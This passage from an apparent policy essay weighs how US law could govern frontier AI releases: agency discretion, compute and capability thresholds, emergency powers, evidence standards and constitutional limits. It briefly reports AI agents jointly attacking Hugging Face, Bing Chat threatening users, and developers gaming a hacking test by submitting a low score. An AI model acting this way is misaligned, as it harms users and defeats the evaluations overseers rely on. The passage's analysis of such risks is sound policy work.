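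Frazier objects almost entirely to missing standards. He wants the government to publish its rules, apply them only to later conduct, and stay within its legal authority. His Cato colleague Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, objects both to missing standards and to approval before release itself. He calls such approval "deeply flawed" even when the process is formal, because it invites political pressure and lets companies capture the regulator. But he prefers a formal process to the present one, because formal decisions come with public reasons and a right of appeal, and he asks Congress for a statute limited to significant risks.

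Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release, and taking part in the voluntary tests gave the company no protection. That is arguably worse for developers than the conclusion Londoño also draws from the case, that companies refusing the tests will probably face retaliation. The case doesn't support that conclusion, because Anthropic didn't refuse.

Chilson and Thierer also oppose an "FDA for AI", but want a statute with clear standards under civilian control. One of Chilson's colleagues at the Abundance Institute went further in a May comment quoted by thezvi, arguing that approval before release would slow deployment, make it harder for new companies to enter the market, and give the executive branch authority that is "ripe for abuse no matter the administration". No threshold could fully resolve that objection, because it rests on distrust of whoever applies the threshold.

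The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) accepts that the cyber risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited rules, but says that restricting access to models raises the same free-speech concerns as the encryption controls it fought in the 1990s. If courts agreed, the law would require published standards. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), a case about a permit for a civil-rights march, the Supreme Court required "narrow, objective, and definite standards" for licences that restrict speech in advance. No court has settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. If it does, even a licensing law with precise standards might be unconstitutional.

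The best argument against any release power is that delay does harm too. While a model is unavailable, defenders can't use it to find flaws in their own systems, and a review office may keep asking for more evidence because people blame it more for disasters than for lost benefits. This argument is persuasive for models whose harm would be limited and repairable, but much weaker for a model that could help somebody start an epidemic, because fines and lawsuits can't undo the deaths. thezvi accepts many of the drawbacks that opponents describe and still supports a well-designed power over the largest models.

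The export-control powers that Lutnick used would remain even if Congress declined to create a licensing system. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies are as urgent as limits on the companies. Anyone who wants no federal power over releases would need Congress to pass such limits, including a restriction on BIS's letters.

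## The case for leaving agencies room to judge

People who want officials to keep their discretion argue that a list of accepted evidence will eventually omit a serious danger, leaving officials without the power to stop it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who also wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, is a prominent defender of this view in the US government. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called export controls appropriate for that purpose. He also said the president would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

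In September, Emil Michael opposed regulating AI before release and preferred to enforce existing laws when products go wrong, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He doubted that any regulation would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. His approach leaves developers alone most of the time and reserves a strong power for rare cases, which would cost most companies less than regular audits and reports.

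Emil Michael's own example weakens the argument for agency discretion. He said that Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model, which shows that officials can act fast. But The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that he promised such controls against companies that do not cooperate with the government, and refusing to cooperate is not evidence that a model is dangerous. He also cited past limits on encryption exports, but the government published the key lengths on which those limits were based.

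Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force created in October. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. It would therefore have to act through agencies such as the Commerce Department, using powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

### Dangers that no list foresees

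A law about individual models could miss a case that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, in which a developer has a powerful autonomous agent that lacks secret data about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Together the two could create serious risks that neither creates alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. A year after they wrote this, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together, and California's new definition of a reportable incident probably did not cover the attack.

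A training-compute figure similarly leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. The effect of this omission is limited because many techniques for using more of that computation stop helping beyond some point, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

Legislators can deal with much of this by listing the dangers they know and adding a general category for others that are similarly serious. Officials who used the general category would have to explain why the new danger was as serious as the listed ones. Orders issued under it could also expire sooner, so that legislators could decide whether to add the danger to the list. The EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold serves a similar purpose.

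A completely open test can also leave decisions to the wrong people. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing the computation that models use after training, cites a scholar named Carey, who argues that the EU's reliance on "systemic risk" as a trigger delegates critical decisions about what counts as a risk to private companies. If officials do not define a vague term, developers have to choose a meaning themselves before each release, and they will probably choose one that suits them.

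### Gaming a single measure

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Nvidia had to redesign its chips to stay under the export limits, but an AI developer might avoid a limit without changing its product much.

Suppose a law covers any model that scores 70 or more on a hacking test, and that scores vary randomly with a standard error of 3 points. A model whose true score is 71 will fall below 70 in about 37 percent of tests. If the developer trains five nearly identical versions, tests each once and submits the lowest result, the chance of a score below 70 is

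1 − (1 − 0.37)⁵ ≈ 90 percent

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond to such tactics by auditing how companies train their models, which would burden both sides heavily without making anyone safer.

The agency can prevent the trick in this example by choosing which version to test and running the tests itself. It can also set thresholds on several measures and cover any model that reaches one of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests this for specialised systems, with one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks. Training compute is harder to manipulate than a test score. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a report for California's government, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) point out that a model with more training tends to perform better at any fixed amount of computation per answer.

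Companies can also game discretion. Without a fixed test, a company can hire people whom the officials trust, or sound cooperative in private calls. Outsiders cannot see those calls the way they can see a model score 69.9 against a limit of 70.

### Tests too unreliable to bind a decision

Small choices in scoring can change a test result enormously, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. If a law tied a recall to such a result, one of those choices could decide whether millions of people lost access to a model. Even a perfect test would leave a problem, because most risks vary continuously while thresholds set sharp boundaries, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes. For example, a threshold of 70 would separate a model that scores 71 from one that scores 69, though the first is hardly more dangerous.

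But officials with discretion see the same unreliable scores. Discretion improves their decisions only if they have other evidence and weigh it well. They usually know less about a model than its developer does, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of what developers know about their products remains proprietary.

A law can account for an unreliable test by using the score to set the burden of proof. For example, a model that scores above 80 could be presumed dangerous unless the developer shows otherwise, and one that scores below 60 could be presumed safe unless the agency shows otherwise. Between 60 and 80, experts would judge the model without any presumption. Developers could then roughly predict how their models would be treated, and officials could still correct for a misleading score.

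### Emergencies

The most persuasive reason for discretion is that agencies may need to act quickly. Attackers may exploit a severe flaw in a model already in use on the day somebody finds it, while a formal study could take weeks. US law already accepts this reason in other fields. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) explains that agencies can skip public comment on a new rule for "good cause", such as to address an urgent threat to national security or prevent widespread disruption of flights.

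In an emergency, an agency can justifiably issue an order before writing its finding, but it still has to write one. The FDA can stop a drug trial by telephone and send its full reasons later. Officials can also decide before any emergency who signs an order, which tests they will run overnight and what would end the restriction. In June, officials acted on what the Atlantic Council calls "criteria the public has never seen", although the sudden jailbreak had not prevented them from publishing criteria months earlier.

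Frequent use of emergency powers could also weaken the government's control over AI. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit in June that an American power to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. Worried customers can download Chinese models, which Washington cannot switch off. By mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Lower prices probably explain much of that share, but sudden shutdowns give customers another reason to choose them.

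### Telling adversaries what to seek

A published capability threshold could show a foreign intelligence service which AI capabilities the US government fears most, and so which ones to develop or steal. Similarly, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legislators who want to regulate the handling of especially dangerous algorithmic secrets could reveal valuable information by describing in advance which algorithms the law covers.

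This concern is serious for algorithms, because a precise description may give away most of the secret, but it is much weaker for general capabilities. OpenAI has already published a definition of critical hacking ability, and any competent intelligence service knows that a model that writes exploits without human help is worth having. Officials can keep the test tasks and any sensitive technical descriptions in a classified annex. If a company challenged a decision based on the annex, a judge or a reviewer with a security clearance could read the annex in private.

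### Whether demanding evidence favours inaction

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments will neglect some risks if they demand strong evidence before they regulate. One reason is that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many have received money from the industry. A good safety record can also mislead. Engineers neglected warnings before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, partly because the shuttle had already flown nine times without disaster.

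Casper and colleagues add that industries have often asked for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The paper compares this with recent statements about AI, including Governor Newsom's demand for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047.

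The paper's remedy depends on distinguishing substantive from process regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as releasing a certain model. *Process* regulation governs how they work, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They defend compute thresholds on this ground, since the main harm from a mistake is that a company does some unnecessary paperwork.

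They list 15 such measures. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. Three states have since passed laws that add incident reporting, another of the 15.

One of the paper's main targets is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not disclose. This objection is a reason to read the article's argument carefully but does not refute it.

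Supporters of evidence-based policy accept that tobacco and fossil fuel companies misused calls for more research. They also want governments to seek evidence by encouraging tests before release, monitoring harm afterwards, requiring companies to disclose more and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. The two sides therefore largely agree on process rules. The evidence-based side puts more weight on *marginal* risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology, which was the basis of Anthropic's defence of Fable 5. It also favours deciding in advance which policy should follow from which evidence, because people who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

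Casper and colleagues argue convincingly against requiring near-certainty, but their argument does not support discretion in particular. How much evidence a government requires is a separate question from when it sets that amount. Congress could pass a law that lets an agency suspend a model at a 5 percent probability of catastrophe, and an official with full discretion could privately insist on 95 percent. The paper also offers little support for the Fable 5 order, which was a substantive restriction based on one unpublished report.

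### Whether companies will share less with the tester

A company may hesitate to show its worst test results to an agency that can use them to stop a release. In Britain, some people want the AI Security Institute to become the regulator, while others fear this would make companies less willing to work with it on research. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, suggests keeping the institute as a separate source of expertise for an independent regulator, much as the National Cyber Security Centre gives advice but does not regulate.

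The worry is reasonable for voluntary testing. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that reporting a bad result brings a 50 percent chance of a $200 million delay, an expected cost of $100 million, while a company that hides the result has a 10 percent chance of being caught. California's maximum fine of $1 million for failing to report an incident would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of silence. A fine of 3 percent of turnover, as in the EU, would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, raising the expected cost of silence to $150 million. Disclosure would then be cheaper, even before counting the damage to the company's reputation.

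Companies therefore need a legal duty to report and a penalty large enough to matter. US officials seem to accept part of this. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said the government would not just "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He discussed outside audits that officials could verify.

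Companies may share less under unpredictable enforcement than under a fixed trigger. A company that knows which findings the tester must pass on can discuss everything else freely. If any finding might lead to a letter like Lutnick's, its lawyers will advise it to say as little as possible. Separating the tester from the regulator helps, but the tester could hardly withhold a finding that a model helps people make a dangerous virus. The law should therefore state how serious a finding must be before the tester has to report it.

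### A mixed design

Many of these replies lead to the same arrangement, in which the law sets the procedure and the main questions, and experts judge each model. It starts with a published compute screen. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing AI, also recommends starting this way. Arnold and Bernardo would follow the screen with capability tests.

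| Part | What the law fixes | What officials still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | A compute figure and a date for reviewing it | Whether to examine a model below the figure |
| Expert examination | Who tests, with what access, and which factors they consider | Which tests suit the model, and how much each factor counts |
| Decision | The available measures and the standard of proof for each | Whether the evidence is strong enough, and which measure suffices |
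| Written reasons | A finding on every factor, with a public version | What has to stay classified |
| Time limit | An expiry date and the evidence needed for renewal | Whether the danger remains |
| Appeal | The deadline and an independent reviewer | How to respond if the reviewer sends the decision back |

The factors could be the severity of the possible harm, what the model adds beyond other available tools, how reliably it performs, how well its safeguards work, and whether anyone can reverse the release. Suppose experts find that a new model completes a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, that no available rival model has done so, and that the safeguards block most such requests. One panel might demand better safeguards, and another might limit the release to trusted partners. Either choice would be consistent with the evidence, so panels would keep considerable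 discretion. But each panel would have to explain its choice, and the developer could appeal if the panel had ignored the rival models. In June, this procedure would have required officials to answer Anthropic's main defence in writing.

The threshold for examining a model also has to match the agency's capacity. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a badly chosen threshold can encourage auditors to produce many poor audits. An agency with a small budget would do better to examine five models thoroughly than 30 in a hurry.

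#### Updating the screen

Arnold and Bernardo consider regular updates perhaps the most important part of an AI law, and they propose several ways to keep an agency from abusing its power to make them. Reviews would follow a predictable schedule, with notice and public comment. A *purpose clause* would limit how far the agency could extend the law. For example, the clause could let it add only the most advanced models and those that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm, so that it could not use a law about catastrophes to regulate ordinary chatbots.

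They would also let a model leave the regime if, after months of use, it had not contributed materially to the risk in question. For open-source models, they suggest a general exemption that the agency could override only by showing, with stronger evidence, that the models materially add to a specific risk and that milder restrictions would not be enough. This protects useful research, but the agency must gather its evidence before release, because an order with a 30-day limit is useless once thousands of people have copied the files.

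#### Free speech

The Constitution may also require a time limit and an appeal. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and carry the burden of proof. Congress could write similar requirements into an AI law.

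### What a statute must contain to grant discretion

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a statute that lets an agency make such decisions must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Van Arsdale and Frazier describe this test as lenient in practice, though they note that some commentators expected the Supreme Court to tighten it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court kept the test, which requires Congress to make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power. A law that told an agency to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable models, and listed the factors and measures, would very probably pass.

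Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts reject an agency's claim to decide a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised it. The risk is greater for an agency that relies on an old or vague law, so a statute should state explicitly that the agency may delay a release or suspend a model already in use. A company could also invoke the doctrine against Lutnick's reading of export law, although judges often defer more to the executive on national security.

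Congress should also state which terms the agency may define. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute merely because it is reasonable. But Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite the federal pesticide law, under which a "pest" includes any organism the agency's head declares one. An AI law could similarly let an agency define "frontier model" within the limits of a purpose clause.

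Federal agencies estimate that making or changing a rule takes between six months and more than four years, and the FDA's average is three and a half years. A capability threshold could be out of date before it took effect. Congress can shorten the process, for example by letting the agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. It can also tie a statute to an outside standard that changes over time, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a regularly updated reference work. An agency cannot do this in its own regulations, which must name a fixed version of the standard.

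Outside evaluators need a similar limit. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court allowed a private company to help run a federal programme because the agency kept the final decision. An AI law that relies on independent evaluators should therefore let the agency reject their findings if it gives written reasons.
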